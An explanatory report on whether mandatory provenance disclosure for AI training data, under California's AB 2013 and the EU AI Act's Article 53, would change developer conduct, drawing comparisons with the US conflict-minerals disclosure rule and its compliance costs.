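# Would mandatory provenance disclosure for AI models and training data change what developers do?

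## What provenance disclosure requires, in AI and in minerals

Provenance disclosure is a statement of where an AI model or dataset came from: its sources, how the developer obtained them, and what earlier models or datasets it builds on. For most of the field's history, developers could choose whether to publish one. The European Union has required one since August 2025 from companies that put general-purpose models on its market, and California has required one since January 2026 from developers who offer generative AI to the public there. Lawmakers hope to inform the public and also to influence developers, who may choose data more carefully when they have to say where it came from, particularly if customers, rightsholders or regulators read the statement and act on it. The United States has a much longer record with a similar policy on minerals from central Africa, which it began in 2010.

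The effect of mandatory disclosure depends first on what developers must disclose, and about whom. Several developers often work on an AI product one after another, and a duty to disclose that applies to only one may reveal nothing about the rest.

### From web page to product

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small company sells an assistant for drafting letters between tenants and landlords. The chain behind the assistant starts with web pages. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies news articles, forum threads and blogs. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, while others download free snapshots from Common Crawl, a US non-profit. Someone then removes menus, adverts and duplicates from the raw pages, filters them for quality, and publishes the resulting dataset under a new name.

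An upstream developer trains a base model on that dataset, plus licensed books, conversations from its own users and text generated by other AI models. It releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A second developer trains those weights further on thousands of questions and answers about housing law and uploads the result, called a fine-tune, to Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. The letters company downloads the fine-tune, adds instructions and a search function, and puts the product on a website.

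The company knows its own documents. It can also read the fine-tune's model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, if there is one. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier survey of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a card. A card often names the base model and may include some information about the fine-tuning data. For everything further back, the company depends on what the upstream developer chose or was required to publish, which tends to describe the data only in broad categories. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, yet outsiders do not know how those crawlers find and select pages. Orr adds that the make-up of licensed, labelled and user-generated datasets is in practice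 just as obscure. So if a blogger asks the letters company whether the assistant learned from her posts, and whether anyone respected her request to stay out of AI training, neither the company nor the developer of the fine-tune can answer from the paperwork.

The upstream developer may have trained its model on answers from a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. The competitor's model and its training data are then part of the letters assistant's lineage. Developers also merge the weights of several models into one. A full record of the assistant's lineage therefore has to list both datasets and models, but a law can require disclosure of the datasets alone.

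### California's AB 2013

California's statute, AB 2013, became law in September 2024 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems and services released since January 1, 2022, free or paid, and the developer must post documentation on its website before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws, lists twelve things that the documentation has to cover:

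1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which general ranges will do
4. the types of data points, meaning the kinds of label in labelled data and the general characteristics of the rest
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or lie entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
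7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose
10. the period of collection, with a notice if collection continues
11. the dates on which the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation, that is, artificial data made from seed data

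Six of the twelve categories begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them without naming a source. Even the first category is subject to the statute's general standard, which requires only a "high-level summary of the datasets" and does not define "high-level". The statute also has no compliance mechanism and no provision on trade secrets, as the legal publisher Conventus Law notes. The law firm Goodwin found no official guidance on how much detail is enough (*California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have so far interpreted the standard as not requiring them to name specific datasets. The statute might be enforceable through California's Unfair Competition Law, which *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) discusses. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the statute, lost in a federal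 court in March 2026 and has appealed.

The exemptions cover only systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or flying aircraft in the national airspace, and systems for national security, military or defence purposes that only federal bodies can use. There is no exemption for small companies or open models. A 2025 maintenance bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), restated the section with the same categories and exemptions.

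Lawyers differ on whether the duty applies to downstream developers. Goodwin advises companies that materially modify other people's models to assess whether they "arguably" fall within the law. Sharron and colleagues say without qualification that the law applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune models. The firm Frankfurt Kurnit also includes some businesses that only deploy them.

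The statute covers downstream developers who substantially modify a model for public use. Its definition of "developer" includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a system for use by members of the public. A substantial modification is a new version, release or update that materially changes functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". The law also defines "train" to include fine-tuning. A fine-tune that barely alters how the system performs does not trigger any obligations. The case for covering deployers is weaker because the definition does not mention deployment. A business that only hosts someone else's chatbot would have obligations only if it counted as having "produced" a service.

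The statute's documentation requirement limits much of the effect of its broad definition on downstream developers. The documentation concerns "the data used by the developer to train" the system, which most naturally means that a fine-tuner has to describe only the fine-tuning data. The required summary must cover datasets "used in the development of" the system, which could be read to include the base model's training data. But the summary is only one item within the documentation, so the narrower phrase governs it. On either reading, none of the twelve categories requires a developer to name the base model, and the twelfth does not require a developer to identify which model produced any synthetic data.

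For the letters assistant, this means the upstream developer, the fine-tuner and perhaps the letters company would each post a page about their own data, with nothing linking the pages. That fits poorly with the purpose stated by the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin. She wanted consumers, as the law firm Perkins Coie quotes her, to be able to judge their confidence in a system and "compare competing systems and services". A consumer comparing two letter-drafting assistants could read both companies' pages and never learn that both are built on the same base model.

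### The European Union's Article 53

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. The provider is roughly the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Commission's working definition, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

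The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on July 24, 2025, divides the training-data summary into three parts.

The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the size of the training data in very broad bands. The three bands for text are under 1 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. If the model is a modified version of another general-purpose model already on the EU market, the provider must also name the original in this part, under "Model dependencies", and link to its summary where one is available.

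The second part covers data sources, and the required detail varies greatly by type. Providers must name and link to any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that kind (text, images and so on) that they used. For commercially licensed datasets, they need only say that they have such licences and for what kind of content. They must name other private datasets only if those are already publicly known. For pages they scraped themselves, they must identify the crawler, describe its behaviour, and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content; small and medium-sized companies may list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Further headings cover user data, synthetic data and any other sources. Under synthetic data, providers must name any general-purpose model on the market whose output they trained on, which California never requires.

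The third part, on processing, covers what the provider did to respect opt-outs from text and data mining under EU copyright law and to remove illegal content.

These categories leave a gap at the start of the chain. Providers must list domains only for pages that they, or someone acting for them, scraped. A provider that uses Common Crawl reports it as a public dataset, with a name and a link, and does not have to list domains. Two developers could therefore train on the same web pages, but only one would have to disclose the main websites they came from.

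Providers do not have to list individual works or disclose the proportions of their sources. The Commission says this balances trade secrets against the interests of people with rights to enforce. It recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. That recommendation may matter more than the template to the blogger in the example, because her site is unlikely to be in the top tenth. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) calls the summary the only routine source of information that rightsholders have about training data, since they cannot inspect the data themselves.

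Article 53(1)(b) also requires a provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their own AI systems. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes this as information about the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex to the Act adds the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated it, so a customer could in principle learn things that the public summary leaves out. A customer who gets too little information can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

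But the letters company would probably receive nothing under this heading. The guidelines on general-purpose models that the European Commission (2025) issued in July explain that providers of free and open-source models are exempt from Article 53(1)(b), unless the model is powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk. Providers lose the exemption if their licence forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above some number of users. Exempt providers must still publish the public summary, because open weights do not necessarily reveal much about training data. So companies that build on open models, where chains of fine-tunes are easiest to form, have only that summary to rely on.

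The guidelines also set an indicative threshold for when a fine-tuner becomes a provider with its own duties. The modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The Commission treats training computation as roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the quantity of training data. Further training of the same model doesn't change the number of parameters, so a third of the computation means about a third of the data. If the upstream developer used 15 trillion tokens, a fine-tuner would have to add about 5 trillion, which is 500,000 times as many as a housing-law fine-tune on 10 million tokens uses.

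Fine-tuners who do not know how much compute the base model took, and cannot estimate it, use a fallback threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 operations. If the base model took 5 × 10^24 operations, a fine-tuner who knows that figure has a threshold of about 1.7 × 10^24, while one who does not has a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22, which is fifty times lower. A base-model developer that withholds the figure can thus create a reporting duty for a fine-tuner, though an ordinary fine-tune will stay below even the lower threshold. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

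A fine-tuner who does cross the threshold reports only the data used for the modification, names the original model and links to its summary. Those links would let a reader trace each model to the one it was built on. Hardly any fine-tune crosses the threshold, so the base model is the only model behind the letters assistant that has to be documented under EU law, and nobody further down the chain has to say that they used it.

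The summary became compulsory for new models on August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, and may leave gaps where information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, if they state and justify them. The AI Office could not enforce any of this until August 2, 2026, and Blankvoort and colleagues found that major providers had published no summaries by January 2026. An amending act in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the training-data summary among the duties the AI Office would now enforce. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent model providers its first formal requests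 for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

### Voluntary formats and pending bills

An AI bill of materials would serve the letters company better than either law. It is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, modeled on the lists that software firms already exchange to find vulnerable components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for models and datasets, and developers can use them to record that one model descends from another. If every developer in the chain filled one in, a program could trace the product back to the named datasets. Neither AB 2013 nor Article 53 requires such a list,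 and its accuracy and completeness depend on what each developer knows and is willing to enter.

Japan issued a non-binding code on the subject in August 2026. In the US Congress, the TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believe the developer used their work. The CLEAR Act would require developers to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. Both bills cover only data, as does AB 2013. Of the compulsory rules in force, only the EU template also traces base models, and it does so only for the few modifications large enough to need a summary.

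### Section 1502 and conflict minerals

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. These are known as conflict minerals because armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo drew money from mining and trading them. The law required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in practice those with shares or bonds on US markets, to find out whether their products contained such minerals and to publish what they found. It did not ban the trade. The hope was that publicity would lead buyers to change their purchasing, and that this would change how the mines operated.

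The mineral supply chain is at least as long as the one behind the letters assistant. Ore passes from miners to local traders and exporters, then to a smelter, a plant that turns it into metal. The metal then goes through parts makers to the company whose name is on the phone. Metal from different mines mixes in the smelter, so later buyers cannot tell where it came from by looking at it.

The SEC's rule of August 2012, which the agency expected to cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion at the outset, has three steps:

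1. The company asks whether any of the four minerals is necessary to the functionality or production of a product that it makes or hires others to make. If none is, it reports nothing.
2. If one is, the company makes a "reasonable country of origin inquiry" to learn whether the mineral came from Congo or one of its nine neighbours. If it has no reason to believe so, or if the metal came from scrap, the company files a short form that describes the inquiry and its result.
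3. If it has reason to believe that the mineral may have come from the region, it must carry out due diligence on the source and chain of custody, following a recognised framework such as the one from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It then files a longer report on what it did, which smelters processed the metal and what it could learn about the mine.

Companies file reports by the end of May each year, and the first were due in 2014. A company that found it had bought from a mine controlled by an armed group could report this and keep buying.

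Two later events weakened the third step. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the requirement that companies describe products in their reports as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'", ruling that it was compelled speech. SEC staff then said a company would need an independent audit only if it chose to call a product conflict-free. In April 2017 the staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that stopped after the second step.

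Section 1502 puts the duty on companies at the end of the supply chain. A phone company, for example, must question its suppliers year after year until someone names a smelter. Article 53, by contrast, puts the main burden on the developer of the base model, who already knows where the training data came from, and AB 2013 requires each developer to describe its own data. Neither law requires a downstream AI developer to question its supplier, so a supplier who stays vague has less reason to fear losing the customer.

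Section 1502 is still the usual comparison because it too relies on disclosure rather than a ban to change what people do at the far end of a long supply chain. It has also been in effect for more than a decade, so researchers have had time to study the mines as well as the disclosure filings.

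## Theory: when disclosure should change a supplier's conduct

A disclosure law changes a company's conduct only if people read what the company publishes and act on it, or if the company expects them to. Researchers have studied when this happens, mostly in older fields such as restaurant hygiene, food labelling and mortgage lending.

### The chain of effects

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen disclosure policies and found that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. They explain the results with a sequence they call the action cycle. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, break it into six steps:

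1. A law compels an organisation to disclose.
2. New information becomes public.
3. Users notice the information and weigh it.
4. Users act differently.
5. The organisation notices what users are doing and weighs that.
6. The organisation changes its conduct.

Since 1997, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, and disclosure there worked at every step. Customers saw the grade while choosing where to eat and could go elsewhere. Research that Fung and colleagues cite found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Labels on hazardous substances in workplaces did much less, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions where they were.

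Users are most likely to act on information that helps with something they already want, that they can understand, and that reaches them when and where they decide. The letters company from the earlier example chooses its model on Hugging Face, but the documentation California requires is on each developer's own website. Someone at the company would have to look for it, and would do so only if the origin of the data mattered to the business.

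The organisation also has to be able to understand its users' reaction and respond to it. Carmakers could not respond quickly to safety ratings because a new design took them three to four years. Similarly, if customers leave a base-model developer because of its training data, the developer may not know why they left. Removing the data from a finished model is also very difficult, so the developer usually has to wait until the next training run to respond.

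Disclosure may change conduct in ways lawmakers did not want. US factories reduced their overall toxic releases after they had to publish them, but some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic, and others changed only how they estimated the totals. A developer could likewise avoid the EU template's list of scraped domains by switching from its own crawler to Common Crawl, and rightsholders would then know less than before.

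The cycle can also work without ordinary consumers. Since 1975, US banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending, which now include applicants' race and income. Advocacy groups used the data to negotiate with particular banks, and regulators consulted the data when deciding whether to approve mergers. Fung and colleagues assessed eight policies and rated three highly effective, including this one. For provenance disclosure, the nearest equivalents to these advocacy groups and regulators are publishers, authors' organisations and data-protection authorities.

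Some companies act before anyone has read their disclosures. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. A developer might likewise drop a dubious dataset to avoid reporting it. This is probably the quickest way for a provenance law to have an effect, but it will happen only if the developer believes that it will have to name the dataset and that somebody will mind.

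### Unravelling: why silence can count as bad news

Economists have also asked why a law is needed, since sellers with good products have a reason to disclose their quality voluntarily if buyers care about it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions this incentive leads almost every seller to disclose, a result known as unravelling.

Suppose that developers differ in the share of their training data that they had permission to use, with shares spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Buyers will pay $1 for each percentage point. If all the developers stay silent, buyers assume the average and pay $50. Every developer above 50% can then earn more by proving its share. Once those developers disclose, buyers know that the silent ones have between 0% and 50%, so they offer them only $25. Developers above 25% now have a reason to disclose too, and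 the offer to those still silent falls again. This continues until only a developer with no permission for any of its data has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers assume that any silent developer has a share of 0%.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that disclosure is cheap. If proving a share costs $20, a developer with 40% would earn $20 either way. Disclosing would bring in $40 less the $20 cost, and staying silent would bring in $20, the average for everyone from 0% to 40%. Developers below 40% therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot tell one with 35% from one with none.

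Buyers also have to notice silence and be suspicious of it. If half of them assumed that a silent developer was average, the bottom third of developers would stay silent even if disclosure were free. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU.

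The assumption that buyers can verify a seller's claims fits AI worst. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that nobody can tell by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data. A model may also have learned from a work without reproducing it. A developer that used pirated books can therefore claim to have licensed everything as easily as one that did, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for the claim. For the theory to hold, buyers must also believe that the developer knows where its model's training data came from. Developers who fine-tune a downloaded model often don't know, which gives those who do an excuse for silence.

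A mandate can fix some of these problems by penalising false statements and requiring a common form that makes omissions easy to see. But if the law accepts broad categories, a developer with carefully licensed data and one with pirated data can both write "publicly available and licensed data". For unravelling to occur, the careful developer would then have to volunteer more detail than the law requires, and buyers would have to draw conclusions about developers that did not.

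### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known sceptics of disclosure laws. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred disclosure requirements, and reviewed studies of how such requirements perform. They concluded that disclosure regularly fails to improve decisions, because success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Lawmakers have to pick the right facts and describe them clearly. Companies have to interpret the rule, collect the information and present it well. Readers have to find the information, understand it and use it. If there were ten such steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time.

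Simplifying a form does not solve the problem if people receive too many forms. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) gives the example of a US regulator that designed a much better mortgage disclosure. It did well in laboratory tests, but it is only one of at least 50 forms that borrowers receive at a real closing.

Disclosure can also make a careful organisation look worse than a careless one. The US Clery Act requires about 6,600 colleges to publish crime statistics. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that if a college encourages students to report crimes, it will record more of them and look more dangerous. Similarly, an AI developer that searches its training data for personal information will probably find more to declare than one that never looks.

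Other scholars think Schneider and Ben-Shahar go too far. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, agrees that disclosure often fails when it is meant to help people think through a complicated choice, but argues that it can also influence quick, intuitive judgements. He would test which disclosures work instead of presuming against all of them. In *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), The Regulatory Review's series of responses to the book, Charles Howland finds the critique weaker for environmental, health and safety disclosures. Eric Orts's essay in the same series, "Defending Disclosure", cites financial reporting and fuel-economy figures as likely successes, and adds that collecting information may prompt a company to review its own conduct. In *Response to Disclosurites* (2015), Schneider and Ben-Shahar again call for an end to "useless" disclosure requirements.

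The critique is a strong objection to Irwin's hope that consumers will compare AI systems by reading about their training data. Few people who want help with a letter to a landlord will read two developers' documentation first. The critique is less convincing when applied to a newspaper publisher with a legal department, which has good reason to read a dozen summaries closely and the staff to do so.

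Ben-Shahar also argues that experts who digest information for the public mostly do not need mandated disclosure. That may be true of a magazine that can buy a car and test it, but much less so of experts studying training data, which outsiders can't inspect. The internal review that Orts describes is plausible here too, since a developer that has never kept records of its sources would have to start keeping some to fill in the EU template properly.

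But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account of how companies respond to disclosure rules applies fully to AI. Companies can follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, often with little risk, because most failures to disclose do not hurt any one person enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

### Three gaps in AI disclosure laws

Shen and colleagues apply this literature to training data and describe three gaps between the intended and likely effects of disclosure laws.

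The specification gap lies between a law's aim and the information it requires. An author who wants to know whether a model learned from her novel needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a document and find out whether it was in the training data. No current data-transparency policy requires this. AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether its datasets include copyrighted material, but copyright covers almost everything people write as soon as they write it, so the answer for a large model will nearly always be yes. Someone who wants to check whether the data represent a whole population would need a large random sample or the entire dataset. And if courts decide that training on copyrighted works is fair use, which US law permits without a licence, even a perfect list would not give an author a claim.

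The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what officials can check and punish. Advocates often compare training-data disclosure to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues examine how well the US enforces its nutrition labeling rules. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

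Enforcement of AB 2013 is even weaker. It would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under that law only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose. A copyright owner who lost money because a developer used her work would not necessarily meet that test. If she did, she could win an injunction or restitution but not a civil penalty, so she would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement.

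Checking a disclosure is hard even for a well-funded agency. An expert with the right access can test whether the developer used the datasets it listed. Showing that the list is complete is much harder, because the expert does not know which other datasets to look for.

The impact gap lies between accurate, enforced disclosure and a change in conduct. Shen and colleagues point out that buyers need an alternative to switch to. Developers train most large models on as much of the internet as they can get, and every model that writes news well may have learned from copyrighted journalism. If so, a customer who objects to one model's training data would find that the alternatives were trained on the same data, and disclosure would not help them choose.

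This may not last. Food companies developed healthier products when they expected labels to create demand for such products, and a developer could in principle train a model only on licensed data for customers who want one. Those customers would choose it only if it were good enough and acceptably priced. Developers may also find cheaper ways to respond to disclosure than changing their data, such as relabelling it or listing thousands of sources in no useful order. When US law made sesame a labelled allergen, companies reported sesame in more foods because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for under-reporting it.

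Unlike customers, rightsholders can act on a disclosure without having another model to switch to. They can demand payment or sue. This makes them the readers most likely to affect a developer's conduct, but it also gives the developer the most reason to hide information from them.

### What candour costs

Shen and colleagues warn that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if complying would expose it to a larger copyright claim. The figures below are illustrative, except for the two penalty rates and the payment per work.

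A hypothetical developer has trained a model on 100,000 works without a licence. Each work could bring a claim of $3,000, about the amount per work in Anthropic's settlement with authors, so its total exposure is $300 million. If naming its sources raises the chance of losing each claim by 10 percentage points, disclosure adds $30 million to the developer's expected liability.

The expected cost of not disclosing is the fine multiplied by the probability of receiving it. Disclosing is cheaper when that expected cost is more than $30 million, so the break-even probability is $30 million divided by the fine.

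| Fine for silence | Total fine | Probability at which candour pays |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500, one violation | $2,500 | Never |
| $2,500, 12,000 violations | $30 million | 100% |
| $2,500, one violation per work | $250 million | 12% |
| 3% of a $10 billion turnover | $300 million | 10% |
| A tenth of that fine | $30 million | 100% |

Under California's rate, the size of the fine depends mostly on how a court counts violations. A court might count a missing web page as one violation, and the fine would then be trivial even if it were certain to be imposed. Counting each work as a violation would produce a far larger total, but that seems unlikely because AB 2013 requires a summary of datasets, not a list of works.

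A one-in-ten chance of the maximum European fine, 3%, would make honest disclosure worthwhile for this developer. But if the developer expected only a tenth of that fine, even certain punishment would just bring it to the break-even point.

The fine is also capped, while the copyright exposure grows with each unlicensed work. If the developer had used a million unlicensed works instead of 100,000, disclosure would cost $300 million, which would equal the expected fine only if the maximum fine were certain. Above a million works, not disclosing would cost less even if the maximum fine were certain, so developers that used the most unlicensed works have the weakest incentive to disclose.

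A developer can also fill in every box in vague terms. The AI Office will not check for particular works, so the probability of a fine for a complete but uninformative summary could be close to zero. This makes vague answers a better option for the developer than disclosing candidly or openly refusing to comply.

A developer can also be honest about its past conduct without behaving better in future. Suppose it is planning its next model and would have a 20% chance of losing a claim over unlicensed works if it kept quiet about them, which gives each work an expected cost of $600. If the law makes it disclose truthfully, the chance rises to 30% and the expected cost to $900. The developer will now also buy licences that cost between $600 and $900 per work. It would have bought cheaper ones anyway, and it still won't buy more expensive ones. If it instead plans to hide its sources and expects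 a 5% chance of the $300 million fine, the law adds only $150 to the expected cost per work, so the only extra licences it will buy are those that cost between $600 and $750.

Lawmakers could strengthen the incentive to disclose without raising fines. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models laws under which people report their own harmful acts. Self-reporting saves enforcement costs because nobody has to catch those who come forward, and it replaces an uncertain punishment with a certain one. People will come forward only if the certain punishment is no worse for them than the risk of keeping quiet. A law could meet that condition by reducing damages for developers who disclose in full. Neither AB 2013 nor Article 53 does this, so developers in the example bear the whole $30 million.

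### How far the mineral comparison goes

The conflict-minerals chain has a counterpart for most of the roles in the AI chain.

| Role | Conflict minerals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mine | Dataset |
| Narrow point, where sources mix | Smelter | Base-model developer |
| Record meant to show origin | Mineral tag | Model card |
| Buyer | Phone maker | Downstream developer |
| Who has to report | Mainly the buyer | Mainly the base-model developer |
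| Whom the law is meant to help | People near the mines | Authors, and people whose data developers use |

Smelters and base-model developers are the closest match. Both mix material from many sources, and there are few of either, so an inspector can cover much of the trade by visiting a handful of sites. Tags and model cards also share a weakness, because somebody can attach a tag to the wrong sack or upload a copy of a model with no card.

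The economics differ more, because data can be copied without being used up. Only one buyer at a time can own a sack of ore, so if enough buyers refuse it, its price falls and an armed group that taxes the mine earns less. If a developer stops using a collection of pirated books, others can still use it, and its distributor may not earn anything from it. The boycott also does not pay the authors. A provenance law has to get developers to license works or leave them out, because it cannot cut off the source's income as Section 1502 was supposed to.

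Having few companies at the narrow point of the supply chain helps regulators in both trades, but it helps buyers less in AI. Refined tin is much the same from one smelter to another, so a parts maker can drop a smelter that refuses an audit. A downstream developer that drops a base model has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on a new one, and the few strong alternatives may have been trained on similar data. But a government can put a duty directly on the few base-model developers that sell in its market, whereas many smelters are abroad and Section 1502 reaches them only through their customers.

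The largest difference is whose conduct the company has to disclose. A phone maker that reports a suspect smelter is describing the conduct of a company several steps up its supply chain. It may be embarrassed, but it can blame the supplier and find another. A base-model developer that reports a suspect dataset is often describing its own conduct to people who can sue it. In this respect, Section 1502 is an easier test of disclosure than the AI laws, because honest reporting does less harm to the company that reports.

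## Company filings and cost surveys under the conflict-minerals rule

A company takes less legal risk reporting on a supplier's mines than on its own training data, but the work can be far greater. Before any company had filed under Section 1502, forecasts of the first year's cost ranged from $71.2 million to $16 billion.

### The forecasts

The lowest cost estimate was the SEC's own, from the start of its rulemaking. Tulane University, which studied the costs in 2011 at the request of a senator's office, considered this too low, partly because it left out many of the businesses the law would affect. The highest estimate came from the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), an industry lobby, which multiplied the 5,994 companies the SEC expected its rule to cover by $2.64 million, the average cost per company of an EU ban on toxic substances in electronics. The SEC dismissed this estimate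 because NAM had not explained why a duty to report should cost as much as a ban.

NAM also added up the costs of separate tasks to reach a lower forecast of $9.4 billion, and Tulane used the same method to reach $7.93 billion. Schwartz and Nelson, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016), went through both line by line. NAM assumed that every company had 2,000 direct suppliers, would spend two hours rewriting its contract with each and half an hour checking each one's information, and would need $1 million of new computer systems. Tulane pointed out that many of those suppliers sell nothing that contains the four minerals, and cut the number to 1,060 for a large company and 86 for a small one. But it also counted the suppliers' own work, at 40 or 100 hours each, which came to $5.1 billion, almost two-thirds of its total. For suppliers, NAM counted only a $25,000 audit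 at one in five of America's 278,000 small and medium-sized manufacturers.

Much of this rested on very little data. Tulane's figure of $205,000 for a small company's computer systems was apparently the average of seven answers to a trade association's survey, and the answers ranged from $12,500 to $750,000. Tulane also cut its supplier count by 60% because many suppliers serve several companies, though it had no figures on how many do. The SEC then combined the two models and made changes of its own. For a large company's computer systems it chose $410,000, double Tulane's figure for a small one. Schwartz and Nelson call this choice "pure guesswork" in their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016).

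According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the SEC's final forecast was an initial cost of $3 billion to $4 billion, then $207 million to $609 million a year. Tulane expected later years to cost more than $100 million each.

### What companies spent

Tulane surveyed companies in June 2014, just after the first reports were due. From 112 replies, it estimated that about 1,300 filers spent $709.7 million, or an average of $545,962 each. Companies with revenues under $100 million spent an average of $190,333, according to *Data Spotlight* (2014) from MSCI, a metals trade body. Posner (2015), a lawyer's summary of a later study by Tulane and the software firm Assent Compliance, adds that filers' own staff spent 6 million hours on the work, which cost $420 million. Posner assigns these figures to the second year of filing, but they must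 describe the first, because MSCI had published the same total in October 2014.

The survey is the best measure available, but fewer than one in ten filers answered it, and those that had spent the most may have been more willing to reply. The table compares the survey with the two forecasts, using the breakdown in The Race to the Bottom's *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High*.

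| First-year cost, $ million | NAM forecast | Tulane forecast | Tulane survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filers' computer systems | 5,994 | 2,563 | 138 at most |
| Filers' audits | 450 | 207 | 0.65 |
| Filers' other work | 1,499 | 26 | 571 at least |
| Suppliers | 1,390 | 5,145 | Not counted |
| Total | 9,333 | 7,941 | 710 |

The surveyed total is about a fifth of the SEC's final forecast and an eleventh of Tulane's. The Race to the Bottom, a law blog, calls the SEC's estimate "quite close", but it uses the SEC's early figure of $71.2 million, which was a tenth of the surveyed total.

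The forecasters' largest error was in the number of companies. They expected 5,994 to file, but only about 1,300 did. Without the supplier costs, Tulane's forecast comes to about $466,000 per company, slightly less than the survey found, while NAM's comes to $1.3 million. Tulane's figure was close partly because two of its errors offset each other. It expected each company to need 40 or 100 hours of work, when the survey implies about 4,600, and it expected companies to spend several times more on computers than they did. Tracing minerals was mostly clerical work. Employees wrote to suppliers, followed up with those that did not answer and tried to interpret the replies.

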